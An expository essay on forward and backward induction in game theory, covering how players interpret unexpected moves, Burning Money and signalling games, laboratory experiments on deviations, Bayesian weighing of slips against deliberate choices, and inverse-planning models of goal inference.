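Theorists in the 1980s and 1990s mostly tried to capture forward induction by adding conditions to an equilibrium concept, often sequential equilibrium. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* points out that this cannot lead to f here. Once g is ruled out, c is better than d for player 1, and e is then the best reply. Player 2 therefore chooses e in every sequential equilibrium, and extra conditions can only select among those equilibria. To get f, a theory must allow player 1 to be wrong about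 player 2, which equilibrium does not.

### The same play with different replies

The second example in Battigalli and De Vito is the game described earlier in which Ann and Bob take turns and either can stop. It follows a game by Reny, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi analyse with these payoffs:

| Who moves | Payoffs if they stop (Ann, Bob) | If they go on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3, 0 | Bob moves |
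| Bob | 1, 2 | Ann moves again |
| Ann | 2, 1 | Bob moves again |
| Bob | 0, 3 | The game ends with 4, 0 |

By backward induction, Bob would stop at his last move to get 3, so Ann would stop at her second move to get 2. Bob would therefore stop at his first move to get 2, so Ann stops at her first move to get 3. If she continues instead, Bob treats it as a slip, expects her to stop at her next move, and stops.

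By forward induction, Ann also stops at once. But if she goes on, Bob reasons that she can't be planning to stop at her next turn, because that plan earns at most 2 and she has just given up 3. He concludes that she plans to go on twice, which makes sense only if she is more than two-thirds sure that Bob will go on twice as well, even though he would give up 3 at the end by doing so. Battigalli and De Vito call this naively optimistic Ann a "simpleton". Bob therefore goes on, expecting her to do the same, and then stops and collects 3.

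Both theories predict that Ann takes her 3 and the game ends, but they prescribe opposite moves for Bob if she doesn't. They agree on the path of play in every finite game of perfect information without ties, where Battigalli and Siniscalchi showed that common strong belief in rationality leads to the backward induction path. Battigalli and De Vito add that when players can move simultaneously, forward induction allows only paths that their version of backward induction also allows, and it may allow fewer. In the concert game, forward induction leaves only the path on which both go to Chopin.

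Researchers who watch only games that go as predicted therefore can't tell how the players would interpret a deviation. Ann may stop at once because she expects that Bob would think her clumsy, or a simpleton, if she continued. To find out which, researchers have to observe what happens after a surprise or ask the players what they would do.

Forward induction does not always disagree with backward induction about the reply. Battigalli and Siniscalchi change the payoffs of the same game to these:

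| Who moves | Payoffs if they stop (Ann, Bob) | If they go on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 0 | Bob moves |
| Bob | 0, 2 | Ann moves again |
| Ann | 3, 1 | Bob moves again |
| Bob | 2, 4 | The game ends with 5, 3 |

A highly sophisticated Ann would still stop at once. But if she goes on, Bob doesn't have to conclude that she is unsophisticated. She may know that he would stop at his last move and still hope that he goes on at his first, so that she can stop at her second turn and get 3. This is the most sophisticated explanation available, so Bob expects her to stop next time, and he stops now to get 2 rather than 1. He would also stop if he thought that her hand had slipped. The only difference is that here he thinks she overestimated how far he would go along with her.

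### Can one plausibility ordering represent each theory?

Each theory usually permits a player many ways of revising beliefs. In *Plausibility Orderings in Dynamic Games*, Perea proved that in every game, a single plausibility ordering can capture all the ways that common strong belief in rationality permits a player, but that in some games no single ordering can do this for common belief in future rationality.

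The elimination procedure suggests why forward induction fits so well. Bob can rank Ann's strategies by how many rounds they survive. In Reny's game, the ranking is:

1. She stops at once, which survives every round.
2. She goes on at both turns, which survives only the first round.
3. She goes on and then stops, which the first round eliminates.

When she goes on, he crosses out the first possibility and moves to the second. Whatever he observes, he consults the same list.

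Belief in future rationality requires a player, at each point in the game, to believe that others will choose rationally from then on, but not that they did so in the past. Suppose Bob opens a game, Ann then makes a move that he can't see, and Bob moves again. One of Ann's two options is better for her whatever Bob does. When Bob opens, he must be certain that she will take the better option. When he moves again, her move is in the past, so he may think that she took the worse one by mistake. To allow for both, an ordering would have to rank the better option above the worse one at the start and level with it later, although Bob has seen nothing of her move in between. Bayes' rule would forbid this change of mind, so the conflict arises only if the theory does not include that rule.

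Perea's theorem shows that forward induction fits the standard theory of belief revision, but not that it is the better way to interpret a surprise. Any one player who treats deviations as slips can have a good ordering, as a slip-first Bob does in the concert game. The difficulty is with the whole set of policies the theory permits, and it can arise just because the theory puts few limits on beliefs about the past. A tidy ranking can also be wrong. The list for Reny's game ranks a naive Ann above one who slipped, even if Ann has never been naive.

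### Which beliefs are possible

Bob can explain Ann's entry as rational only if he thinks she might have expected him to choose Chopin. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, study what happens when a group takes some beliefs for granted. They imagine a society with a "lady's choice" convention, in which everyone expects a woman who gets to choose in such a game to pick her favourite outcome. In their version, Bob has the outside option and Ann responds to his entry. With the roles swapped to match the concert game, the convention is that everyone expects Bob to insist on Mozart, and everyone knows that everyone expects it.

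Entering is then irrational for Ann, since she can expect only 1 from it. If she enters anyway, Bob cannot explain it by a rational plan, because entering is rational only if she expects Chopin, and he thinks she does not. His strong belief in her rationality no longer constrains his choice, and he may choose Mozart. Ann therefore stays out, even though every player reasons by forward induction, which was supposed to exclude this outcome.

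Battigalli and Friedenberg worked out what forward induction can lead to under all such restrictions. The answer is a set of strategies for each player, called an extensive-form best response set, that meets these conditions for every strategy in it:

- The strategy is optimal for some system of conditional beliefs.
- Under those beliefs, the player strongly believes that the other player is using a strategy from the other set.
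- Any other strategy that is optimal under the same beliefs also belongs to the set.

The concert game has three solutions. In the first, Ann enters and both go to Chopin. In the second, she stays out and Bob would choose Mozart. In the third, she stays out and Bob might choose either concert.

Allowing more beliefs can therefore remove an outcome. Battigalli and Siniscalchi had shown this with two small models of the same game. In the first, every possible Ann expects Bob to choose Mozart, and staying out is consistent with forward induction. The second adds an Ann who expects Bob to choose Chopin and a Bob who would choose it, and forward induction then leads to Chopin.

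They recommend using models with every possible belief, so that no hidden restriction affects the result. This suits strangers, who have no reason to rule anything out. Battigalli and Friedenberg's approach is better suited to people who share a history, because their customs are part of what they know about each other. Its drawback is that an outsider can no longer work out what an unexpected action will mean from the payoffs alone, and also has to know which beliefs the players consider impossible.

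If Bob thinks it very unlikely, but not impossible, that Ann expects Chopin, strong belief still requires him to explain her entry that way. A convention therefore protects the outcome in which she stays out if people cannot imagine anyone doubting it, but not if they merely follow it almost always.

### Actions that no rational plan explains

Suppose staying out were worth 4 to Ann instead of 2. Then no belief about Bob could justify entering, so if she entered, Bob would have to give up his strong belief in her rationality. Going to either concert would then be consistent with forward induction.

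Given Battigalli and De Vito's distinction between plan and behaviour, Bob still has to decide which belief about the other player to keep. He will conclude that she slipped if he still believes that she plans optimally, or that she planned badly if he still believes that she does what she plans. Strong belief in rationality does not favour either conclusion.

Battigalli and De Vito also examined a stricter theory, in which everyone always believes that people do what they plan and, when surprised, first gives up the belief that they plan well. They proved that the two theories allow the same strategies. The earlier models of forward induction, which did not include slips, therefore correctly predicted what players who reason in this way can do.

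A small change in the payoffs can flip Bob's reaction. If staying out is worth 2.9 to Ann, entering for Chopin is rational only if she is at least 97 per cent sure that he will be there, yet strong belief requires him to be certain that this is what she was thinking. If staying out is worth 3.1, entering has no rational explanation, so strong belief places no restriction on how he interprets it. The chance that she pressed the wrong button is presumably the same in both cases, but strong belief depends only on whether a rational explanation exists, not on how likely it is. Defenders can reply that the theory describes ideal players who never slip, but that makes it a poor guide to dealing with agents who do.

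Uncertainty about payoffs causes the opposite problem, since it makes rational explanations too easy to find. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) considers games in which players think that any strategy might, under some possible payoffs, be the best one whatever the others do. Bob could then explain Ann's entry by supposing that she hates staying out and loves Mozart, or just as easily that she hates staying out and loves Chopin, so he learns nothing from her entry about where she is going. The paper proves that forward and backward induction then allow the same strategies, and that neither rules out any strategy that a weaker concept, interim rationalizability, does not.

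The paper treats this as a reason not to assume such a wide range of payoffs without good grounds.

### Moves made to be interpreted

If Ann knows that Bob looks for a purpose in whatever she does, she can choose her actions for their effect on him. Forward induction protects him in one respect. In the three-move game discussed earlier, Ann could profit from a deliberate "mistake" if it made Bob expect another one. But if Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he expects her to stop at her next turn, so he stops first and she gets 1 instead of 2.

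In the concert game, by contrast, forward induction is what makes her entry pay. A related game, known as Burning Money, takes this further. Suppose Ann has no outside option, but can publicly destroy 1 unit of her own payoff before the two of them choose a concert. With the concert payoffs used so far, the rounds of elimination go like this:

1. Burning and then choosing Mozart earns Ann at most 0. Without burning, she can expect at least 3/4 by choosing the better concert, whatever she believes about Bob. So she never burns and chooses Mozart.
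2. If Bob sees her burn the money, he therefore expects Chopin and goes there.
3. Ann can now count on 2 by burning and choosing Chopin. Not burning and choosing Mozart earns at most 1, so she never does that either.
4. If Bob sees that she has not burned the money, he therefore also expects Chopin and goes there.
5. Ann keeps her money, and both go to Chopin. She gets 3 and he gets 1.

Ann gets her favourite outcome without burning money, only because she could have burned it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi note that strong rationalizability selects the forward induction outcome in this game, while a simpler procedure of Stalnaker's does not. Stalnaker's players assume that the others are rational whenever they can, but they do not look for the highest degree of sophistication. That is not enough for the fourth step, where Bob has to assume that Ann foresaw how he would react if she burned the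 money. Probably few people would draw this conclusion from seeing somebody not burn money, and if Bob did not draw it, he would have no reason to favour Chopin.

Ann is not deceiving Bob in either game, since she really does go to Chopin. He does worse only because she can predict him. She can deceive him when he is wrong about her payoffs. Suppose again that staying out is worth nothing to her, but Bob thinks it is worth 2. When she enters, he thinks she has given up 2 and must be heading for Chopin, although she has given up nothing. He goes to Chopin, and she can join him there and get 3.

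In a signalling game, one player, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, does not, and acts first. Under the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, the receiver responds to an unexpected action by ruling out any type of sender who would do worse by taking it than in equilibrium, however the receiver might sensibly respond. This reasoning identified a weak player as the one who ordered quiche. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that applying the criterion amounts to strongly believing that the sender is rational, expects the equilibrium to be played and believes that the receiver is rational.

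Cho and Kreps themselves warn that the criterion treats a deviation as a conscious attempt to break the equilibrium. That is plausible if the sender knows what everyone else normally does. But a visitor who doesn't know that strong and weak players both order beer might order quiche because it is on the menu. An opponent who applied the criterion would conclude that the visitor is weak and start a fight, even though the visitor could be strong.

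## How people interpret unexpected moves in experiments

Forward and backward induction often predict the same path of play, so experimenters who want to tell them apart need a player who leaves that path. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) programmed a computer to leave it often.

### Playing against a computer that goes on

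Fifty students at the University of Groningen, who knew little or no game theory, played a game in which a marble dropped through trapdoors on a screen. Each student controlled some of the trapdoors and the computer controlled the others. The bin where the marble landed determined what each side scored. After 14 practice games, each student played each of six games eight times, in layouts that changed so that repeats were hard to recognise. Students earned 10 euros for taking part and 4 cents for each point.

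One of the games was a version of Reny's, with the computer in Ann's role and the student in Bob's. Another swapped two of the computer's payoffs:

| | Computer stops at once | Computer stops at its second move | Most it can get at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Game 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the computer goes on at the start, the student should stop in both games under backward induction. Under forward induction, the student should go on in Game 1, like Bob in Reny's game. In Game 2, however, giving up 2 makes sense as a way of getting 3, so the student should expect the computer to stop at its next turn and should stop before it does.

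Students were told that the computer always played a best response to some plan they might have, and that it did not learn from earlier games. Anyone who believed this had to regard its first move as deliberate. The experiment therefore tested what people infer from a deliberate move, not whether they would otherwise have taken the move for a mistake.

The students went on more often in Game 1 than in Game 2, as forward induction predicts. Forty-two of the 50 went on at least as often in Game 1 as in Game 2, but this count includes anyone who went on equally often in both.

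A shortened version of Game 1 casts doubt on that explanation. It began with the student's first move, so there was no earlier move to interpret, and under both theories the student should stop. If students went on in the full game because of forward induction, they should have gone on less often in the shortened one. Only 6 students did, 4 of them by a small margin, while 24 went on more often. Another pair of games gave a similar result. Most students went on at least as often in the full version, where forward induction required it, as in the shortened one, but only 12 went on more often, and 17 went on less often.

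Ghosh and colleagues suggest that many students looked ahead to the computer's next choice. In Game 1, it would choose between a certain 2 and a chance of 4, and in Game 2 between a certain 3 and a chance of 4. A cautious opponent is more likely to stop for 3 than for 2, which gives students a reason to stop first in Game 2, whatever the computer did earlier. Several students described the computer's choices this way afterwards. Only one student whose choices fitted forward induction gave an explanation that resembled it. Attitudes to risk can explain the difference between the games, but the advantage of moving first cannot, because the computer moved first in both. Ghosh and colleagues therefore called their evidence inconclusive.

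In *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017) then designed a second experiment to rule out this explanation. They changed the payoffs so that the two games differed only in what the computer had given up before the student's first move. In Game 1 this was more than the computer could get by stopping at its second move, and in Game 2 it was less. The stakes were also higher, since each of the 50 new participants was paid for one randomly chosen game at 3.75 euros a point.

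Participants were still significantly more likely to stop in Game 2, and the risks ahead could not explain this because they were the same in both games. But most individuals hardly distinguished between the games. Fourteen stopped at least twice more often in Game 2, 5 did the opposite, and 31 showed little difference. In the shortened game, only 13 stopped more than half the time.

Confusion about the payoffs doesn't explain why so many participants went on. In Game 1, they reached their last move 181 times and chose the option that was better for them 179 times. In their written answers, 40 of the 50 described taking a risk themselves, and 39 described the computer as taking one. Some also wanted to cooperate, because going on led towards the outcomes with the highest total payoff.

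Many participants did not think the computer's first move needed explaining. The design may have contributed to this, because the computer continued in six of the eight rounds of each full game. After a few rounds, participants had good reason to expect it to continue, so the move no longer deviated from the plan they attributed to it.

### Giving up a safe payoff

In an earlier experiment on a game like the concert game, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one of two players choose between a guaranteed payoff and playing a battle-of-the-sexes game (*Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*). The option changed how people played, but the results gave only limited support to forward induction.

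Cooper and colleagues concluded that part of the effect came from giving the option to only one player, which created a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for people to expect each other to choose it. Ann and Bob might meet at Chopin because Ann is the player with the option, without Bob considering what she gave up.

Experimenters can test whether Bob infers Ann's intention from her giving up an outside option by making that option worse than meeting at either concert. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* analyses a version of such a game from Cooper and colleagues' experiments. Ann would then have reason to enter whichever concert she had in mind, so Bob can't tell which it is from her entry, but she still stands out as the only player with an outside option. If players nevertheless favour her preferred concert, Bob need not have inferred anything from what she gave up.

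Bob might also go along with Ann out of gratitude. Shahriar, in *The Power of An Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point*, points out that in earlier experiments the second player earned less from the outside option than from the first player's favourite outcome. The first player therefore did the second a favour by entering. The concert game avoids this problem because Bob gets 2 if Ann stays out and only 1 if they meet at Chopin.

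Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that players in the Burning Money game burned money in only about 6 per cent of cases, too few to show much about how people interpret the move. In a control version, the first player merely chose between two identical games. That choice could not reveal a plan, yet it still helped the first player to get their preferred outcome. The advantage can therefore arise without forward induction, and Huck and Müller attributed it to moving first. It appeared when people saw the game as a tree but not when they saw it as a table of payoffs.

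Asking people for their reasons gives evidence more favourable to forward induction. Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, collected detailed reports from people playing a battle of the sexes with an outside option. Many showed an excellent understanding of forward induction, and reports of this reasoning corresponded more closely to how people played than reports about the advantage of moving first. A small fraction of participants understood the argument but lacked confidence that others would. Such a person may take the outside option even though they would interpret another player's entry as deliberate, so that choice reveals little about how they interpret other people's moves.

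### When fairness competes with forward induction

*An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) reports results from 1989 and 1990 in which forward induction did badly. In 13 sessions in Bonn, 154 students played a bargaining game with two possible agreements. If both players proposed the equal division, each got 6. If both proposed the unequal one, player 1 got 9 and player 2 got 3. If their proposals differed, they got nothing.

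In each of 50 rounds, chance decided whether the two players played this game directly or player 1 could first take an outside option worth 7 points to player 1 and 4 to player 2. For a player who only wants points, giving up 7 makes sense if the aim is to get 9, so forward induction leads to the unequal division. But if both players see the equal division as the obvious agreement, player 1 expects only 6 and should take the 7.

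Player 1 took the outside option 88 per cent of the time, and the forward induction outcome occurred in less than 2 per cent of plays. The few times that player 1 gave up the option are more informative about how people interpret a surprise:

| | Bargaining game alone | After player 1 gave up the option |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 proposed the unequal division | 11% | 57% |
| Player 2 proposed the unequal division | 4% | 18% |
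| They agreed on the equal division | 86% | 38% |
| They agreed on the unequal division | 1% | 13% |
| They failed to agree | 14% | 49% |

Player 2 proposed the unequal division more often after player 1 had given up the outside option. The appeal of an equal division can't explain this increase, because the bargaining payoffs were the same in both cases. The player who moved first in the bargaining stage varied between sessions, but this made no difference. The increase could still reflect a focal point, though, because only player 1 ever had the outside option.

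The other 82 per cent may not have taken player 1's move for a mistake. Let p be the probability player 2 gives to player 1 proposing the unequal division. Agreeing to it is worth 3p, and proposing the equal division is worth 6(1 − p), so player 2 should agree only if p is above 2/3. Player 1 proposed the unequal division 57 per cent of the time. A player 2 who knew this, and considered every such proposal deliberate, should still have proposed the equal division.

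Player 2 may also have understood the move and refused to reward it. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people reject very unequal offers, and Balkenborg and Nagel cite an estimate that 40 to 70 per cent would reject a division like 9 to 3. If just over two ninths of those in player 2's position did so, player 1 would get less than 7 on average after giving up the option in order to aim for 9.

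Fairness could also explain why some players gave up the option and then proposed the equal division. They may have slipped or miscalculated, but they may also have preferred 6 each to 7 for themselves and 4 for the other player. If player 2 responds with the equal division, they may think either that player 1 slipped or that player 1 deliberately chose fairness.

In the last five rounds, participants submitted complete strategies, which shows how they would have responded to moves they rarely saw. In 77 per cent of these strategies for player 2, player 2 proposed the equal division in both versions of the game. In 19 per cent, player 2 proposed the unequal division only if player 1 had given up the outside option, in line with forward induction. Such strategies were more common in sessions where player 1 had more often given up the option and then proposed the unequal division. Some participants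 had probably learned what the move meant from experience rather than by thinking about the payoffs.

Caution could also explain why player 1 takes the 7. If player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to make either proposal, aiming for 9 has an expected payoff of only 4.5. Balkenborg and Nagel find this explanation convincing for their own data. But it does not explain why forward induction predicted play well in an experiment with a symmetric battle of the sexes, so they believe fairness matters too.

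Level-k thinking, a model of how people with limited reasoning play, starts from this kind of caution. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random, a level-2 player expects the other to be at level 1, and so on. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* extends the model to unexpected moves by assuming that players believe others are at the highest level below their own that fits the moves they have seen.

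In the concert game, a level-1 Ann expects 1.5 from entering for Chopin, so she stays out and takes 2. If she enters, Bob can only conclude that she is choosing at random, which is neither a slip nor a rational plan, and he goes to Mozart. If staying out were worth 1.4, a level-1 Ann would enter for Chopin, and a Bob at level 2 or above would go there too. Forward induction predicts that they meet at Chopin in both cases. An experimenter could compare the theories by lowering the value of the outside option from just above 1.5 to just below it.

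### Measuring the interpretation directly

To test whether people can tell slips from choices, an experimenter needs a record of what the first player planned. Ann could privately submit her whole plan to a computer that carries out each move but has a known 10 per cent chance of switching it. Bob would see only that she had entered. Before choosing a concert, he would state how likely he thinks it is that she planned to enter and that she will choose Chopin. The experimenter can pay him for accuracy because both questions have correct answers.

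Both questions are necessary. If Bob says only that he expects Mozart, an experimenter can't tell whether he thinks Ann slipped or planned badly. His choice of concert alone doesn't reveal what he expects either, because he prefers Chopin only if he gives it a probability above 75 per cent. He may therefore go to Mozart even if he thinks Chopin is 70 per cent likely.

An experiment could separate the effect of Ann's intention from the advantage of moving first by adding a second condition in which chance alone decides whether she enters, and Bob knows this. The payoffs and the order of moves would stay the same, but Bob could no longer infer a plan from her entry. Experimenters have done something similar with money burning by not telling the first player which of two keys would burn the money. Second players yielded more often after a deliberate burn, but an accidental burn hardly affected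 them.

Asking people what they expect another player to do might make them reason more carefully. In their second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues asked half the participants, just before they moved, what the computer would do next, and asked the other half only after the game. The two groups made similar choices, so at least the timing of the question had little effect on behaviour.

People also do not always act on the beliefs they report. In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) studied games in which two players take turns and either can end the game, and asked players what they expected their opponents to do and to believe. Players were less likely to choose the option that would earn them the most, given their stated beliefs, when both could gain by continuing than when the total payoff was fixed. Researchers who infer beliefs from choices alone are therefore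 more likely to be wrong in games that leave room for cooperation.

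## Weighing mistake against choice with probabilities

If Bob knows from experience how often people press the wrong button, he can use Bayes' rule to weigh whether Ann's entry was a mistake or a deliberate choice.

Let s be the slip rate, the chance that Ann presses the button she did not mean to press. Let c be Bob's prior for a deliberate entry, meaning the probability he gives beforehand to her planning to enter for Chopin. Otherwise, he thinks, she plans to stay out, and to choose Mozart if in. She enters on purpose with probability c(1 − s) and by mistake with probability (1 − c)s, so

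P(she meant to enter, given that she enters) = c(1 − s) / [c(1 − s) + (1 − c)s].

With a slip rate of 2 per cent and a prior of 5 per cent, Bob now puts the probability that Ann meant to enter at 0.049/0.068, or about 72 per cent. He should still go to Mozart, because Chopin is the better choice for him only above 75 per cent. With a prior of 10 per cent, the probability is 0.098/0.116, or about 84 per cent, and he should go to Chopin. His best choice changes at a prior of about 5.8 per cent.

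These figures assume that Ann makes no second slip when she chooses a concert. If she also picked the wrong concert 2 per cent of the time, the chance of Chopin would fall to 71 per cent with the lower prior and 83 per cent with the higher one, but Bob's choices would stay the same.

A deliberate choice is the likelier explanation when c(1 − s) is greater than (1 − c)s, which simplifies to c > s. A plan that Bob thought very unlikely can therefore be the best explanation if a slip is even less likely. This means an unexpected action is stronger evidence of an agent's plans when the agent rarely slips. If Ann slips only once in a thousand times, and Bob initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that she planned to enter, he should be 91 per cent sure that she meant to enter once he sees her do it.

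Probabilities also remove the sudden jump that strong belief produces when Ann's payoff from staying out passes 3. At 2.9, few people would be sure enough of finding Bob at Chopin to enter, so c is small. If c is below the slip rate, Bob should think she slipped, even though a rational explanation exists.

He may need to consider more than two explanations. Suppose he gives a 10 per cent prior to Ann planning to enter and choose Chopin, and a 5 per cent prior to an Ann who can't bear to stay at home, expects him to choose Mozart and plans to go there too. After she enters, he should be 90 per cent sure that she meant to, but only 60 per cent sure that she will choose Chopin, so he should go to Mozart. A small doubt about Ann's payoffs changes his choice, although he is surer than before that she did not slip. Levine, Kreps and Fudenberg (1988), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*,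 raise a similar concern about theories that reject some equilibria as unreasonable. An analyst who can reject an equilibrium in one exact game, but not in games arbitrarily close to it, may doubt whether to reject it at all.

### From small probabilities to plausibility orderings

If c and s both shrink towards zero, Bob becomes certain beforehand that Ann will stay out. What he would think if she entered depends on which of the two shrinks faster. The table gives the probability that she meant to enter, for smaller and smaller values of a number ε:

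| How the probabilities shrink | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% | Ordering in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = ε², s = ε | 8% | 1% | 0.1% | Slip first |
| c = 3ε, s = ε | 79% | 75.4% | 75.0% | Tied, with probability 3/4 |
| c = ε, s = ε² | 92% | 99% | 99.9% | Choice first |

A plausibility ordering can therefore represent a comparison between two vanishingly small probabilities. Bob has the slip-first order if the probability of a deliberate entry becomes negligible relative to that of a slip, and the choice-first order if the reverse is true. If the ratio of c to s approaches a positive number k, the explanations tie in the ordering, and the probability that she meant to enter approaches k/(1 + k).

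*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) traces this way of approximating probabilities to the philosophers Ernest Adams and Wolfgang Spohn. Each claim gets a rank n, meaning that its probability is roughly proportional to εⁿ, so a higher rank means a less plausible claim. *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities* (2013) derives the rules for ranks from those for probabilities. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. The rank of two things both happening is the rank of one plus the rank of the other given the first.

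If one slip has rank 1, two independent slips have rank 2. Suppose Ann's plan to enter for the Chopin concert has rank 3. When Ann enters, Bob thinks she slipped. If he then sees her walk into the concert, he should conclude that she slipped again, because two slips are still more plausible than the plan. If the plan had rank 1.5 instead, seeing her walk into the concert would change his mind, and he would conclude that she had meant to go there all along.

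Ranks are exact only in the limit, because their link to probabilities depends on ε being infinitesimal, as *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) stresses. A slip rate of 2 per cent is not infinitesimal. Ranks also ignore how many explanations there are. Ten different slips with a probability of 1 per cent each add up to 10 per cent, but their combined rank is the same as the rank of one slip. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* defends the approximation by arguing that most everyday decisions involve fairly low stakes. That does not help Bob, whose best choice depends on whether a deliberate entry is more than three times as likely as a slip.

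### Inverse planning

In the concert game, Bob has only a few plans to compare. Someone watching a stranger in the street has to consider many possible goals, and needs a way to predict what a person with each goal would do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who walks down the street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have just finished one errand and be hurrying to the next.

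Their proposal is that people understand actions by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer imagines how someone with each goal would plan, checks how well the observed actions fit, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) is proportional to P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

In the model, agents usually choose the best action but sometimes choose a worse one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer errors. If Ann expects Bob to choose Mozart, staying out is worth 2 to her and entering is worth 1. With β at 4, she enters about 1.8 per cent of the time. If staying out were worth 3, she would enter only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Errors that lose more value are therefore rarer, as in Myerson's proper equilibrium.

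Baker and colleagues tested versions of this model on people who watched animated figures move through mazes towards possible goals. They found quantitative support for the model and concluded that people can attribute goals that change along the way.

However, the rule for errors treats every departure from the best action as a separate accident. This suits someone who takes one wrong step, but not someone who walks all the way to the bus stop before realizing they forgot their keys. The second person carried out many steps correctly while following a mistaken plan.

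### Modelling mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended inverse planning to cover such cases. Their simulated agent can go wrong in three ways:

- It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. An agent that wants to spell "pear" may start building "paer", and correct itself later.
- It can plan badly, because it thinks only a limited number of steps ahead and searches imperfectly. It follows the resulting plan until the plan runs out, then plans again.
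- It can carry out a random action in place of the one it planned.

Only the random action is a slip. An agent with a confused goal or a bad plan carries out its current plan exactly, so the observer should expect the error to continue for a while. The model infers the original goal by simulating hundreds of such agents with different goals and giving more weight to those that behave like the observed agent.

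In one experiment, people watched an agent move through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the agent used up its key on the first of two doors on the way to the red gem, without collecting the other keys it would need. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see it would never reach it. The new model's inferences matched theirs. The older kind of model, which assumes that the agent has worked out the best route from every position, shifted probability towards the yellow gem, because that was the only gem the agent could still reach.

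In the other experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it built "paer", people were confident that it was trying to spell "pear". The older model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

| | Gems | Words |
|---|---|---|
| People included in the analysis | 18 | 27 |
| Animations | 16 | 16, of which each person saw 10 |
| Correlation between the full model and people's judgments | 0.87 | 0.86 |
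| People who noticed a mistake when there was one | 81% | 70% |
| People who correctly said there was no mistake | 100% | 100% |

Alanqary and colleagues compared the full model with the older one and with versions that each lacked one kind of mistake. The full model matched people best overall in both experiments, but not for every type of mistake. In the gem task, models that allowed only random actions did slightly better on animations where the agent took a few false steps. In the word task, the older model did well even on planning errors, probably because these errors looked like slips and took only one or two moves to undo.

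The samples were small, and the researchers fitted each model's settings to the same judgments they used to test it. But when they tried many other settings, the full model usually still matched the judgments better than the other models did.

These experiments measured how well people infer goals, not how well they tell mistakes from choices. Participants correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time, so they could often work out the goal without knowing what had gone wrong. They could do this because the goal stayed the same whether or not the agent made a mistake. Bob cannot, because Ann's goal depends on whether she meant to enter.

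### Deliberate remarks with unintended effects

An agent can do what it planned and still have an effect it did not intend. In *The Computational Structure of Unintentional Meaning* (2019), Ho, Korman and Griffiths use the example of Lisa, who visits Paul's new apartment and tells him the bedroom curtains are horrible, not knowing that he has just chosen them. Paul learns that she dislikes the curtains and, because he knows he picked them, concludes that he has bad taste, though Lisa still thinks his taste is good. If Lisa had watched him put them up, the same words would have been an insult.

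The model gives Lisa and Paul separate records of what each has seen. Paul uses his own record to work out what the remark implies about him, and he uses Lisa's record to work out what she could have expected it to imply. In both versions of the story, he thinks less of his own taste after the remark. He also concludes that she expected this, but only in the version where she saw him hang the curtains.

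Ho and colleagues tested these predictions on 100 people, each of whom read one of ten short stories. Readers thought the listener would feel about equally bad whether or not the speaker had seen what the listener did. But they were less likely to think the speaker had expected or wanted to hurt the listener if the speaker had not seen it. Thirty-five readers misjudged whether the speaker knew, but the pattern was the same with or without them.

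An observer should ask what an agent had seen before asking what it meant. But what the agent had seen may not reveal its intent, because an agent can know that its action will hurt someone without acting for that reason. The readers' answers about what the speaker expected and what the speaker wanted were strongly correlated, which suggests that the readers did not separate the two much. Ho and colleagues also point out that a speaker can deliberately insult someone in a way that could pass for a blunder.

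More recent models apply inverse planning to harder settings. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers both what an agent wants and where it believes objects are, and updates those beliefs as the agent looks into containers. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also infers goals and beliefs together, but returns to a single noise setting for all other causes of suboptimal actions. It can recognise an action based on a false belief, but it cannot represent bad planning separately. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines inverse planning with language models. Such a combination could help address how observers come up with the list of possible goals, a problem that Alanqary and colleagues set aside.

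### The identification problem

Bayes' rule can only distinguish between explanations that predict different actions. If a different goal, a false belief and poor planning all lead to the same action, observing it does not change their relative probabilities. Economists and computer scientists call this an identification problem.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a man looking for lunch. He sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but turns off just before he gets there and eats at a doughnut shop, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where he started. If he wanted the cafe, he should have kept going, and if he wanted doughnuts, he should have gone to the nearer branch. He may prefer the farther branch, he may not have known that the nearer one was open, or he may have meant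 to go to the cafe and given in to temptation when he smelled the doughnuts.

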